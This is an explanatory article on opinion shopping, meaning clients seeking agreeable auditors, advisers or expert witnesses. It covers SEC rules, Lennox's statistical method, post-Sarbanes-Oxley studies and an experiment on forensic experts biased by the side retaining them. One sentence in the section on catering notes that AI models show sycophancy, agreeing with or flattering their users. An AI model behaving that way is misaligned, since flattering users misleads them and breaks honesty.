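# Opinion shopping and advice commissioned to justify a decision already made

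## What opinion shopping is, and how it differs from seeking a second opinion

Opinion shopping is approaching several advisers, or switching between them, to get the opinion one wants. For example, a homeowner who wants to take out a wall might ask one structural engineer after another whether the house can stand without it, stop at the first who says yes, and later show the buyer of the house only that engineer's letter. Companies do it with auditors and credit-rating agencies, litigants with expert witnesses, and governments with reviews and legal advice. Rietberg (1988), in *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, found a complaint about the practice in a 1926 speech by George O. May of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse.

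Every case involves an adviser, a client and an audience. The client is the person or body that chooses, pays for or consults the adviser. The audience is whoever the opinion has to convince, such as investors, a court, voters or a board. Sometimes the client and the audience are the same person, as when a patient visits doctors until one of them calls a lump harmless.

### The definition in auditing

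Accounting has the most exact definition of opinion shopping, because US regulators needed one. US public companies must have independent accountants audit their financial statements. If the statements follow generally accepted accounting principles, the profession's common standards, the auditor gives an "unqualified", or clean, opinion. Any other opinion alarms investors. Yet the company chooses and pays its auditor, and can dismiss the firm at any time for almost any reason.

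The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, defines opinion shopping as a company's search for an auditor who will back an accounting treatment that serves its reporting objectives "even though that treatment might frustrate reliable reporting". *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, the study of accounting estimates from which this wording comes, points out that the SEC worries about more than clean opinions. A manager may want an auditor who will accept a single estimate that raises reported profit, such as how long a machine will last.

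The SEC's definition of opinion shopping has two parts, the company's aim and the damage to its accounts. A company that looks for an agreeable auditor but still ends up with correct accounts does not meet this definition. Outside accounting, the broader sense, based only on the aim, is more useful because often nobody can establish afterwards which opinion was right.

Rietberg describes a hypothetical manufacturer that expects to spend heavily on a new technology for several years before earning anything back, which would hurt its reported results. Its finance staff propose creating a subsidiary that would sell stock to outside investors. The manufacturer would dominate the subsidiary's board and lend it the research money in return for notes that the manufacturer could convert into stock at any time. The company's auditors object that the two companies would be separate only in form, and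 insist on combined accounts. A second accounting firm is willing to approve separate ones. The auditors still refuse and warn that they will qualify their opinion, so the manufacturer replaces them with the second firm.

Nobody in this story had to lie, and no accountant changed their mind. Aulana Peters, then an SEC commissioner, told a comic version of it in a speech to accountants, *The Accounting Profession* (1985). Two executives go to a men's clothing shop at lunchtime, find the accountant rack and try on a few accountants until one makes them look better than they should.

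A client can shop for an opinion without changing advisers. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, count a company as a shopper if it dismisses an auditor who is more likely than a replacement to give a bad opinion, or keeps one who is less likely to. A list of companies that switched auditors would miss those that shopped by keeping their auditor.

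### Four routes to a favourable opinion

In selection, the client picks an adviser who already holds the view the client wants. The SEC's case against Broadview Financial, a savings and loan holding company, seems to be an example. Broadview had counted a $4 million fee as revenue, although the money came out of its own loan to the buyer of a piece of land. When its auditors learned the source of the money, they called for a correction. Broadview took the question to four other large accounting firms, and its search ended with a firm that accepted the treatment. Broadview later corrected its accounts in a settlement with the SEC, without admitting guilt.

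Catering differs from opinion shopping in that the adviser bends the opinion towards the client's wishes to win or keep the work. Rietberg suspected that catering was the more pervasive problem in auditing, because an auditor who knows that another firm would sign may sign too, without any threat from the client or any change of auditor for a regulator to notice. Artificial intelligence (AI) models can do something similar with no fee at stake. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user "sycophancy".

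Allegiance is when an adviser's judgment drifts unintentionally towards the side that hired them. Critics in the 1980s accused auditors of growing too comfortable with the managers who appointed them, and auditor-client relationships that had lasted as long as 30 years came up at a 1985 congressional hearing.

In suppression, the client obtains unfavourable opinions and then withholds them, leaves them in draft or declines to publish them. The SEC's 1988 disclosure rules left room for this. The SEC had proposed in 1987 that a company changing auditors disclose its consultations with any other accountant whose view differed materially from the new auditor's, but it deleted that requirement from the final version. The adopted rules, which the SEC (1988) described in its annual report as covering "potential opinion shopping situations", required the company to report consultations with the auditor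 it went on to hire, but not with the firms that had said no.

These routes are hard to tell apart from outside. The public record doesn't show whether the firm that agreed with Broadview had always read the rules that way or adopted that reading to win a new client. The distinction matters because a remedy for one route can have no effect on another.

If the client is selecting an adviser who already agrees with it, every adviser may be sincere, so punishing advisers for dishonesty achieves nothing. Instead, somebody else has to choose the adviser, or the client has to name everyone it asked. If advisers cater to the client because they fear losing work, a remedy has to change their financial incentives or the risk they face. Someone other than the client can pay them, they can be appointed for a fixed term, or a regulator can impose penalties that cost more than the client is worth. In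 1984, the SEC penalized three partners of an accounting firm who had let two savings and loan companies improperly defer losses after the companies dismissed their previous auditors. It barred two of the partners for three years from working for companies that file with it, and barred the third from any work for public companies.

Such penalties do little about allegiance, since the adviser believes the opinion. Rotating advisers may help, as may keeping them from knowing which side is paying. Rules about advisers can't prevent suppression, where the client withholds advice it received, because the advisers may have done their work perfectly. Preventing that requires the client to publish the advice, and ideally to announce publicly beforehand that it was going to ask for it.

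Remedies can also work against each other. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US auditors, raised the idea of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, which could plausibly reduce allegiance. Newton and colleagues recount the objections. Firms competing for the new engagements might cater to clients by offering favourable treatment, and a former chief executive of the accounting firm Deloitte added that companies could disguise opinion shopping by presenting a voluntary change as a compulsory one. The board dropped the idea in 2013.

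### Legitimation: advice after the decision

Much commissioned advice arrives after the client has already made up its mind. Using an adviser's opinion to justify a decision already made is called legitimation. Opinion shopping concerns how the client obtained the opinion, and either can happen without the other. For example, a board may decide on a merger, then commission a report from the first consultant it thinks of, who sincerely and correctly supports the merger. The report still played no part in the decision, so anyone who cites it as the reason for the merger is mistaken.

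The sociologist Carol Weiss, who had worked extensively with the US government, described seven ways officials use research in a 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. She thought officials rarely use research the way most people imagine, by commissioning a study to answer a question and then acting on the answer. This requires an identifiable decision, people with the authority to make it, clear findings that arrive on time, and no strong opposing political interest.

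Two of Weiss's other models describe legitimation. In the political model, decision-makers have already taken a position, based on interest, ideology or intellect, that research is unlikely to change, and they use findings as ammunition for it. Weiss thought this was acceptable if all sides had access to the research, since research with ready-made partisans is more likely to affect the outcome. In the tactical model, the findings hardly matter. An agency points to the existence of a study to deflect criticism, associates itself with well-known researchers for prestige, or funds academics who will defend its budget. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives a shorter scheme drawn from Weiss's work, which includes tactical use alongside research applied directly to a decision and research that changes how officials think.

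Weiss also saw that a client may not need to commission anything, because so many research generalisations circulate that advocates of almost any policy can find some to support them. The client can select from published research instead of choosing among advisers.

Martha Feldman and James March's *Information in Organizations as Symbol and Signal* (1981) examines how people in organisations use information. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises its argument. If information served decisions, people would gather it before deciding, use what was relevant and finish with what they had before asking for more. Feldman and March observed that members of organisations instead "ask for reports and do not read them" and act before receiving the information they requested.

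Some of this excess information gathering has mundane causes, such as overload, or staff whose job is to collect data that others are supposed to use. Some is defensive. Managers know that people will judge their decisions in hindsight, so they gather more than they can use in case the outcome embarrasses them. But Feldman and March put most weight on symbolism. Gathering information signals that a competent person made the decision properly, and gathering more strengthens that signal.

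On this account, legitimation requires neither bad faith nor a particular conclusion from the adviser. A manager can sincerely order a report because careful people do so, and then never open it. Unlike such a manager, Weiss's partisans care what the report says, so they have a motive to shop for opinions.

Feldman and March also described the effect on the audience: "Competition among contending liars turns persuasion into a contest in (mostly unreliable) information." A decision-maker who knows that others choose their evidence strategically should not assume it is unbiased. The usual response is discounting, or trusting a favourable opinion less because the client chose it. The opposite error is selection neglect, or judging the evidence presented as if nothing had been left out.

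### Honest reasons to ask again

The first adviser may be wrong, know less about the question than someone else, or be biased against the client. Clients also change advisers for reasons unrelated to the opinion. Peters conceded that many companies switched auditors for lower fees or a wider range of services. Rietberg distinguishes such "auditor shopping", which can be entirely legitimate, from opinion shopping.

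Competent advisers also disagree, and Newton and colleagues describe one example. A US auditor who finds a flaw in a company's internal financial controls must decide whether it is a "material weakness", which requires an adverse opinion on the controls, or only a "significant deficiency", which does not. The choice depends on how likely the flaw is to let a serious misstatement through and how large the misstatement might be. Unless such an error has already occurred, the auditor must rely mostly on judgment. A company that thinks its auditor is too severe may well be right, but the same room for judgment also helps a company that merely wants the milder label.

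Rietberg thinks defenders of a free choice of auditor are wrong to compare it to the routine practice of getting a second medical opinion, for two reasons. Patients want to know what is wrong with them, whereas a company shopping for an opinion already knows the answer it wants and needs someone to make that answer credible. And a diagnosis mainly affects the patient who asked for it, while an audit opinion is for investors and creditors, who know far less about the company than its managers do.

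The argument about motive is the stronger of the two. Some patients visit doctors until one gives the answer they hoped for, and a medical opinion sometimes has an outside audience, such as an insurer or an employer. A second opinion can also be proper when third parties rely on it. Rietberg acknowledges that managers may in some cases be negligent if they don't get an additional engineering report or asset appraisal.

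### A test for telling them apart

The difference between opinion shopping and seeking a second opinion depends mostly on whether the client would have asked again after a favourable answer and whether the audience learns of every answer.

A client who keeps asking until someone approves is more likely to get a false approval. Suppose the homeowner's wall is holding up the house, and each engineer, judging independently, has a one in five chance of wrongly approving the plan. A homeowner who asks one engineer and accepts the answer gets a false approval 20 per cent of the time. One who is prepared to ask five, and stops at the first approval, gets one with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, even though each engineer is as careful as before. If the buyer sees all the letters, four refusals and one approval will rightly worry them. A buyer who sees only the approval, and trusts it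 as if only one engineer had been asked, is showing selection neglect.

Seeking a second opinion only after bad news can still be honest. A patient who feels well and is told she is dying has good reason to check, even though she would never have checked a clean bill of health, because the diagnosis is surprising and the treatment drastic. She differs from an opinion shopper in that she tells the second doctor what the first one found and, if the second agrees, does not look for a third. Advisers can look for the same behavior in their clients. Professional standards required a new auditor to ask why the previous one had disagreed with the company, and Peters thought it especially damning that the accountants in the 1984 savings and loan case never asked.

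Because motive is hard to prove, regulators have mostly focused on disclosure. In 1985 the SEC asked for comments on three possible rules. The mildest would have made companies disclose that they had sought other accountants' opinions only if they also changed auditors. A stricter one would have made them disclose any request to another accountant for an opinion on an accounting issue, whether or not they changed auditors. The third would have made them name every accountant they consulted before changing their accounting principles. The comments were overwhelmingly negative, and respondents objected most to the second rule.

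### Four questions for each case

Opinion shopping looks different in a courtroom and in a ratings agency, but in both it matters who chooses the adviser, who pays, what is disclosed and who the audience is. A client free to choose its adviser can pick the one whose opinion suits it. An adviser who hopes for more work from the client has a reason to cater to it, and one who has long depended on the client may gradually come to side with it. Disclosure determines how much the client can suppress and whether anyone can allow for what is missing. A professional investor may know how the client obtained an opinion and discount it accordingly, while a juror or voter may not. If the client is the only audience, nobody else can catch the omission.

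The answers are unfavorable for American company audits of the 1980s. Managers chose the auditor, and the company paid. Investors learned of a change of auditor and of some disagreements, but might not learn about the firms that had refused. The audience was everyone who bought the company's stock or lent it money.

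## Companies that change auditors to get a clean opinion

An auditor who does not give an unqualified, or clean, opinion on a company's annual accounts has three alternatives. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a particular problem, such as a disputed accounting treatment or records that the auditor could not check. An adverse opinion means that the auditor thinks the accounts are misleading as a whole. A disclaimer means that the auditor could not gather enough evidence to give an opinion.

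Auditors rarely issue the harsher opinions. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) examined 19,273 annual opinions on US companies from 1996 to 1998 and found 11 qualified opinions, 13 disclaimers and no adverse opinions.

Most of the opinions that Lennox classed as unfavourable, 1,175 of 1,321, warned that the company might not survive. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014) describe the US standard for these warnings in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*. The auditor asks whether there is substantial doubt that the company can keep operating for a year from the date of its accounts, and then considers the managers' plans for rescuing it. If the doubt remains, the auditor must add a going-concern warning. The warning usually accompanies an unqualified opinion, so a company can keep accurate accounts and still receive the warning.

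A going-concern warning can push down a company's share price, prompt a credit downgrade and make it harder to raise money, just when the company needs cash. Managers may also lose pay or their jobs.

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Since 2004, the act has required auditors to report on a company's internal financial controls as well as its accounts. If a material weakness remains at the end of the year, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on the controls. Newton and colleagues argue that managers have more reason to avoid this opinion than a going-concern warning, because investors can usually foresee financial trouble from losses and missed debt payments but have almost no way to learn about weak controls except from the auditor's report.

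### Why the early studies found no gain

Chow and Rice in 1982 and Krishnan in 1994 looked for opinion shopping among US companies by comparing opinions before and after a change of auditor. Companies tended to replace their auditors after bad opinions, but they were not significantly more likely to get a clean opinion from the new auditor. The usual conclusion was that shopping either did not happen or did not work.

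More recent raw figures, from Choi and colleagues' study of US audit opinions from 2004 to 2012, look much the same. Among companies that had received a going-concern warning the year before, 84 per cent of those that kept their auditor and 82 per cent of those that switched received another. Among companies with no warning the year before, 11 per cent of those that switched received one, against 5 per cent of those that kept their auditor.

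Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that a new auditor's opinion should be compared with the one the old auditor would have given that year, not with the old auditor's last opinion. Suppose that 100 companies replace their auditors as their finances worsen. Thirty of them had bad opinions the year before, and 40 get bad opinions from their new auditors. If the old auditors would have given bad opinions to 60, switching reduced the number of bad opinions by 20, even though the number rose from the year before.

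### Estimating the opinion that nobody gave

Nobody can observe the opinion that a dismissed auditor would have given, so Lennox estimates it from companies that kept their auditors. He begins with a statistical model of opinions, fitted to all the companies in the sample, whether or not they switched:

Pr(bad opinion) = Φ(a + bL + cX + D(d + eL + fX))

L is 1 if the company had a bad opinion last year and 0 otherwise. X stands for measures of the company's condition, such as profit, debt, size and growth. D is 1 if the company replaced its auditor this year and 0 otherwise. The other letters are weights estimated from the data, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total score into a probability.

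Lennox then works out the formula twice for each company. Setting D to 1 gives P1, the predicted chance of a bad opinion if the company replaces its auditor. Setting D to 0 gives P0, the predicted chance if it keeps the auditor. Each company therefore has a prediction for both the choice it made and the one it turned down.

In his US estimates, new auditors were a little stricter than old ones with companies that had a clean opinion the year before, and much more lenient with companies that had a bad one. In a simple version of the model, where changing auditors does not alter the weights on the company's finances, d is 0.17 and e is −0.85. For a company with a clean opinion last year, a new auditor therefore adds 0.17 to the score, which raises a 5 per cent chance of a bad opinion to about 7 per cent. For a company with a bad opinion last year, a new auditor changes the score by 0.17 − 0.85,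 or −0.68, which lowers a 60 per cent chance of another bad opinion to about 33 per cent.

The last step is to test whether companies act on the difference:

Pr(replacing the auditor) = Φ(g + h(P0 − P1) + kZ)

Z stands for other reasons companies change auditors, such as rapid growth or decline. If h is positive, companies are more likely to replace their auditor when a new one is less likely to give a bad opinion, which Lennox takes as evidence of opinion shopping. The same rule applies to an individual company.

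| | P1 below P0 (new auditor more lenient) | P1 above P0 (old auditor more lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| Company replaces its auditor | Counts as shopping | Does not count |
| Company keeps its auditor | Does not count | Counts as shopping |

### Shopping by staying, and the threat to leave

Newton and colleagues trace the bottom right cell of the table, where a company shops for an opinion by keeping its auditor, to Teoh's 1992 theoretical paper. In her account, a company compares the opinions it can expect from its current auditor and from possible replacements before deciding whether to switch.

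The auditor can make the same comparison and may give a clean opinion for fear of dismissal. This is called catering, and it leaves researchers no switch to study because the company keeps its auditor. Choi and colleagues trace this argument about threats to Ronald Dye. Not all theorists accept it. In a 2006 model by Lu, neither the threat to leave nor the shopping itself makes auditors less independent.

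Lennox's method can detect some of this, because an auditor who has softened under threat would have a low P0. But so would an auditor who sincerely thinks the company is healthy, which is why most of the solid evidence about harm comes from companies that switched.

### British and American companies in the 1990s

Lennox first applied the method to British companies from 1988 to 1994. He found that they would have received bad opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices about their auditors. That left open whether the early US studies had used a poor method or American companies behaved differently. There was some reason to expect a difference, because a US company had to file a public notice when it changed auditors, whereas a British one did not have to tell the London Stock Exchange.

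His later US study used the same method on data from 1996 to 1998 and found shopping there too. The companies dismissed 828 auditors. In 142 of these cases, or 17 per cent, the predicted chance of a bad opinion was lower with the new auditor, by an average of 18 percentage points. In the other 686 it was almost 2 points higher on average. Across all 828, the average fall was less than 2 points, which partly explains why studies that pooled every change of auditor had missed the shopping.

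The 142 dismissals also came later, on average 49 days before the end of the financial year covered by the new auditor's report, compared with 105 days for the others. A late dismissal gives managers more time to find out what the present auditor will say and to find a more agreeable replacement. It also leaves the replacement less time to discover problems. Lennox suggested that regulators ban late changes.

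He also looked at audit committees, the groups of directors who are supposed to oversee the audit for shareholders. Companies had to disclose whether the committee had approved a change of auditor. Committees approved 38 per cent of the dismissals that looked like opinion shopping and 65 per cent of other dismissals.

A missing approval could mean that nobody had consulted the committee. Lennox checked this using the number of committee meetings, which was higher in years when the company changed auditors. Committees met about as often in the cases that looked like shopping as in the others, so he concluded that many of them had considered the dismissal and objected. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because companies did not publish how committees voted.

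The objections did not prevent these dismissals. Audit committees that Lennox's model predicted would object lost more of their independent members that year, but not significantly more of the members with family or business ties to the company. Either managers removed the directors who opposed them, or the directors left to protect their reputations. Lennox could not tell how often committees succeed in stopping a dismissal, because a company that keeps its auditor has nothing to disclose.

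### After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made audit committees directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, and required all their members to be independent. If opinion shopping had happened only because managers chose the auditor, it should then have become much rarer.

Newton and colleagues found that opinion shopping continued with the new opinions on internal controls. They studied 11,361 annual audits from 2005 to 2011 at companies that had used a Big Four accounting firm the year before. Only 322 of these audits followed the dismissal of an auditor. The researchers estimated that companies would have received adverse opinions on their controls more often if they had made the opposite choice about keeping or dismissing their auditor.

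The pattern was strongest in cities where rival audit offices had similar shares of the market, so an unhappy client could easily go elsewhere. It was also much stronger for dismissals in the second half of the financial year. Of the companies that dismissed their auditors that late, 54 per cent moved to a firm outside the Big Four, compared with 33 per cent of those that dismissed them earlier. The evidence was weaker for moves between Big Four firms.

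Newton and colleagues also asked whether opinion shopping explained the fall in reported material weaknesses, from 629 in the first year of the new reports to 141 in 2011. They concluded that it did not, because companies shopped about as much in 2005–2007 as in 2008–2011. They did find evidence of opinion shopping among companies that reported no weakness in years whose accounts later turned out to be wrong.

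Newton and colleagues found no shopping for going-concern opinions in the same period, although they did find it in data from before the Act. *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*, however, uses Lennox's method on financially distressed US companies from 2004 to 2015 and reports that companies with going-concern warnings succeeded in shopping for clean opinions. The difference between the samples probably matters a good deal. Fewer than 1 per cent of the companies that Newton and colleagues studied had a going-concern warning, so few had reason to shop for a clean opinion.

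*Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality* (Chung, Sonu and colleagues, 2019) found that distressed companies successfully shopped to avoid going-concern warnings. The same four researchers wrote the 2014 study of switching and fees. An American Accounting Association press release, *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), gives figures for about 3,560 companies over nine years. Among the companies the study classified as shoppers, 16 per cent received a going-concern warning, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, soon after the Act created a new regulator for auditors, and then returned to its earlier level.

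The press release also says that 57 per cent of the companies shopped, but that figure is the share whose decision to keep or replace their auditor matched their interest in a clean opinion. One of those two choices will nearly always have the lower predicted chance of a bad opinion. A company can easily make that choice without considering the opinion, especially since most companies keep their auditor every year out of habit. The share that was seeking a clean opinion must be smaller, but this method cannot measure how much smaller.

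Among the 142 companies that later filed for bankruptcy, 45 per cent of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Chung and colleagues found that the excess of missed warnings was concentrated among shoppers that had changed auditors, as was the excess of accounts that companies later had to correct. Companies that "shopped" by keeping their auditor did about as well on both measures as companies that had not shopped, which is what one would expect if many of them had done nothing deliberate.

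### Changing the partner instead of the firm

A company can also stay with the same accounting firm but try to change the engagement partner, the person in charge of its audit. In the best-known case, Arthur Andersen removed Carl Bass, one of its technical experts, from its work for the energy company Enron. Enron's managers had pressed for this after he questioned some of their accounting.

*Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) tests for opinion shopping in China, where partners sign audit reports by name, so researchers can track them. Chen, Peng and colleagues applied Lennox's method to 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012, but looked at changes of partner instead of changes of firm. They excluded changes required by partner rotation rules.

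Companies got cleaner opinions by having their accounting firm assign a new partner. This was more likely to work if the company was important to the firm's income, and less likely if the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. In the successful cases, the new partners had given clean opinions more often than the partners they replaced, and the companies' reported earnings were of lower quality. The accounting firm is catering to the client even if the partner it assigns is sincere.

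Chen and colleagues point out that China was a likely place to find this, because competition for clients was fierce, auditors faced little risk of lawsuits, and partners in the same firm differed widely in strictness. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, used the same method on a long run of Spanish data. They found that companies shopped successfully by changing audit firms but not by changing partners, so the Chinese result may not hold in other countries.

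### Honest disagreement or a weaker auditor

A cleaner opinion from a new auditor may be correct. *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement* (Dye, 1991) presents a theory in which companies replace auditors for an innocent reason. If the auditor and the company have the same information, and the accounts can convey it, the company generally has no reason to replace the auditor. But managers may know something the auditor does not, such as that a large customer is about to sign a contract. If the accounts reflect only what the auditor knows, investors will think the company is worse off than it is. Replacement becomes more likely as the managers' private news gets better and the auditor's view gets more pessimistic.

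Choi and colleagues call this kind of motive "switching for a different view" and contrast it with "switching for impaired independence", where the company wants an auditor who will give in to pressure. Both would lower the chance of a going-concern warning, so Lennox's comparison of P0 and P1 cannot separate them. The companies' later accounts and audit fees can help, because a company whose new auditor simply took a different and better view should not have more errors in its accounts or need to pay extra.

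Choi and colleagues found that companies that appeared to have switched auditors for a better opinion had more accounts that later needed correcting than other companies, and more profit that rested on managers' discretion instead of cash received. They also paid higher audit fees. This suggests that the auditors' independence was impaired, though Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a new auditor might also charge more for a risky client.

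Changes in accounting estimates provide similar evidence. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, a 2018 working paper, examined the footnotes to the accounts of 1,528 US companies that switched auditors between 2004 and 2015. It separated changes that managers chose to make from those forced by outside events, such as the settlement of a lawsuit. In the three years before a switch, 2 per cent of annual reports contained a profit-raising change that managers had chosen. In the three years after it, the likelihood rose by about 2.5 percentage points. Other changes in estimates became no more common.

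Companies that made new estimates after switching auditors were more likely to have to restate their profits downwards, and their shares performed worse, which suggests the new estimates were not more accurate. The researchers could not tell whether the new auditors had gone along with the managers or had been too new to the company to notice the problem. The later version of the study, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors Who Allow Them to Opportunistically Report* (Defond, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), identifies several things that limit this kind of shopping, including a high-quality new auditor and strong corporate governance.

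The best evidence for the innocent explanation comes from companies that stay with their accounting firm but move to another of its offices. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) found that US companies avoided going-concern warnings this way. But the companies that succeeded in avoiding a warning tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, and they moved to offices that rarely gave warnings to companies that went on to survive. Their reported earnings were also of higher quality afterwards than those of companies whose moves had not succeeded. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, a university web article about the work, adds that these clients were more likely to choose larger offices with relevant expertise.

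The two sets of results are compatible. A company that moves to a larger office of the same firm remains under that firm's name, standards and reputation. According to the press release on the distressed companies, those that changed firms while shopping tended to go to auditors outside the Big Four, which had less reputation to lose and less money to pay damages. The firms and offices that took on the most shoppers also did poorer audits for their other clients, according to the release. A move to a weaker firm therefore warrants more suspicion than a move within the same firm.

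### What a predicted opinion cannot prove

All of this evidence depends on predictions of opinions that auditors never gave. Newton and colleagues report that their model is very good at distinguishing companies with adverse opinions from companies without them, scoring 0.913 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But that score only covers opinions that auditors issued. Nobody can test the model's predictions of what a dismissed auditor would have said.

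An auditor also knows things that are not in the published figures. If a dismissed auditor had found signs of fraud, the model, which uses only ordinary financial figures, would estimate P0 too low and might miss an obvious case of shopping. If instead the managers had good news that the auditor did not know, as in Dye's theory, the model would count the company as a shopper even though the new auditor's clean opinion was correct.

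Motive is even harder to establish, because a company that switches to save money counts as a shopper if the new auditor also happens to be more lenient. Companies gave a reason for only 163 of the 828 dismissals in Lennox's US study, most often lower fees (55 cases). He got almost the same result after removing the companies that had given reasons, which is only partly reassuring.

His model of dismissals also leaves out a company's previous opinion, though it takes account of finances, size and growth. Companies tend to replace their auditors after a bad opinion anyway, and new auditors were more lenient with those companies. Managers who fired an auditor out of annoyance would therefore look the same in the data as managers who had calculated their chances of a better opinion. The 17 per cent is best read as the share of dismissals from which a company stood to gain a better opinion, and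 it probably overstates the share made for that purpose.

The late dismissals, the objections of audit committees and the later errors strengthen the case that companies shop for opinions, because none of them follows automatically from how the method sorts companies. Together they make it likely that some companies shop successfully, and that those that change auditors to do so get worse audits. The number of companies that succeed is uncertain.

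### What investors can learn from a change of auditor

A US company that changes auditors has to tell investors. Under the rules as Lennox described them in 2002, it had to promptly file a Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events to the SEC. The company had to disclose any disagreement with the departing auditor, any unfavourable opinion from the two preceding years, and whether the audit committee recommended or approved the change. The accounting profession's own rules required the departing auditor to notify the SEC separately, so that the agency could identify companies that had failed to file.

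Disclosure lets investors discount the new auditor's opinion, and some do. In 1982 Smith and Nichols found that share prices fell when companies disclosed disagreements with their departing auditors. This makes opinion shopping expensive for managers who own shares. Repeated changes also led investors to suspect opinion shopping at the online retailer Overstock.com, which replaced the accounting firm PwC with Grant Thornton in 2009 and Grant Thornton with KPMG soon afterwards.

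But a notice that a company has changed auditors does not explain the change, as recent figures from the US audit regulator show. *Data Points* (2025), a statistical note by staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, covers 2005 to 2024. About 3 per cent of companies a year announced a major restatement, which means telling investors that they can no longer rely on accounts already published. Of these companies, 29 per cent had changed auditors in the year before the announcement, compared with 11 per cent of companies in general in a given year.

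These rates imply that roughly 8 per cent of companies that change auditors announce a major restatement within a year, compared with between 2 and 3 per cent of those that do not. An investor has good reason to look more closely at a company that has just changed auditors. But the figures do not show that the companies were shopping for a clean opinion, and some of the restatements may be a sign of the opposite. A restatement corrects accounts that have already been published, so when it comes soon after a change of auditor, the old auditor may well have approved those accounts and the new one may have found the mistake.

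Troubled companies are also more likely to make errors and to lose their auditors, whether or not they want a lenient one. Sometimes the auditor resigns. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk*, a study of US auditor changes from 2003 to 2014, separates planned departures, which fall between the audit report and the next shareholders' meeting, from abrupt ones at other times of year. The abrupt departures were more closely linked to risky clients and more likely to be resignations. A simple count of auditor changes before restatements does not distinguish an auditor who resigned because the accounts looked dangerous, as investors would want, from one who was dismissed after refusing to sign.

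## Litigants who choose agreeable expert witnesses

A US litigant who consults five experts and calls one of them to testify can usually keep quiet about the other four, whereas a US company that changes its auditor has to announce it. American and English trials are adversarial, meaning each side gathers and presents its own evidence and a judge or jury decides between them. If a case depends on a technical question, such as whether a doctor was negligent, each side usually hires its own expert to testify to the judge or jury.

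### How lawyers find and prepare an expert

Lawyers can often predict an expert's opinion before hiring them, according to the law professor Christopher Robertson in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014). They read the expert's publications and earlier testimony, ask other lawyers, and look at advertisements in magazines for plaintiffs' lawyers. In many fields, experts have a reputation for favouring plaintiffs or defendants. Robertson cites a study of doctors who often testified in lawsuits over brain injuries at birth, in which only 21 per cent came close to dividing their cases evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

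The litigant pays the expert, often hundreds of dollars an hour. The litigant's lawyers explain the background and the legal question to the expert, who usually first hears about the dispute from one side. The lawyers then decide whether to use the expert's opinion.

The opposing side learns a lot about experts who will testify but almost nothing about those who will not. *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (Gelbach, 2014) sets out the rules for US federal civil cases. A party must name the experts it expects to call, normally at least 90 days before trial, and hand over a written report of their opinions, reasons and data. The other side can also question them under oath before trial.

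If a party consults an expert but does not call them, the opponent ordinarily cannot find out what that expert concluded. The rule has an exception for "exceptional circumstances", and courts have disagreed about whether opinion shopping qualifies. A federal court in Louisiana decided in 1990 that it did, and one in Alabama rejected that reasoning in 2000. When Gelbach wrote, the Supreme Court had not settled whether an opponent could learn the names of such experts.

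Since 2010, the federal rules have also protected drafts of a testifying expert's report. Schachtman Law (2015), a legal blog, reports that courts have still made experts hand over notes that were neither drafts nor protected messages to the lawyers.

### The same offenders scored for opposite sides

Some US states can confine sex offenders after their prison sentences end if they are likely to offend again. Experts for the state and for the offender often score the same person on the same standard instruments. The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini found that in real cases the state's experts tended to give higher risk scores. But lawyers might have chosen experts who were already severe or lenient.

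To separate the two explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested practising experts who did not know they were in an experiment. According to *Bias in the Court*, an article in the magazine Pacific Standard, the researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two instruments if they would come back to score case files, supposedly for an out-of-state justice agency, at $100 a file. They recruited 118 people from 15 states, and 108 returned three weeks later.

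Each expert then met a retired attorney, by then a professor, who posed as a practising lawyer. He told half of them, chosen at random, that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He gave a 15-minute talk suited to that side and left. According to the investigators' report on the grants database Grantome, he also hinted at more paid work. Every expert scored the same three files from real past cases, and some also scored a fourth, about an offender with very few psychopathic traits. Only four of the 108 guessed that the job was fake.

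The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for judgment than the Static-99R. Experts using the PCL-R rate traits such as lack of remorse, for a total of up to 40 points, while the Static-99R score is based mostly on facts about the offender, such as age and previous convictions.

On all three main files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers also paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial would. In 29 per cent of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3 per cent of the time. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person come within two points of each other 92 per cent of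 the time.

The effect on the Static-99R was smaller. In 18 to 20 per cent of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was higher by more than twice the instrument's standard error, a measure of its usual imprecision.

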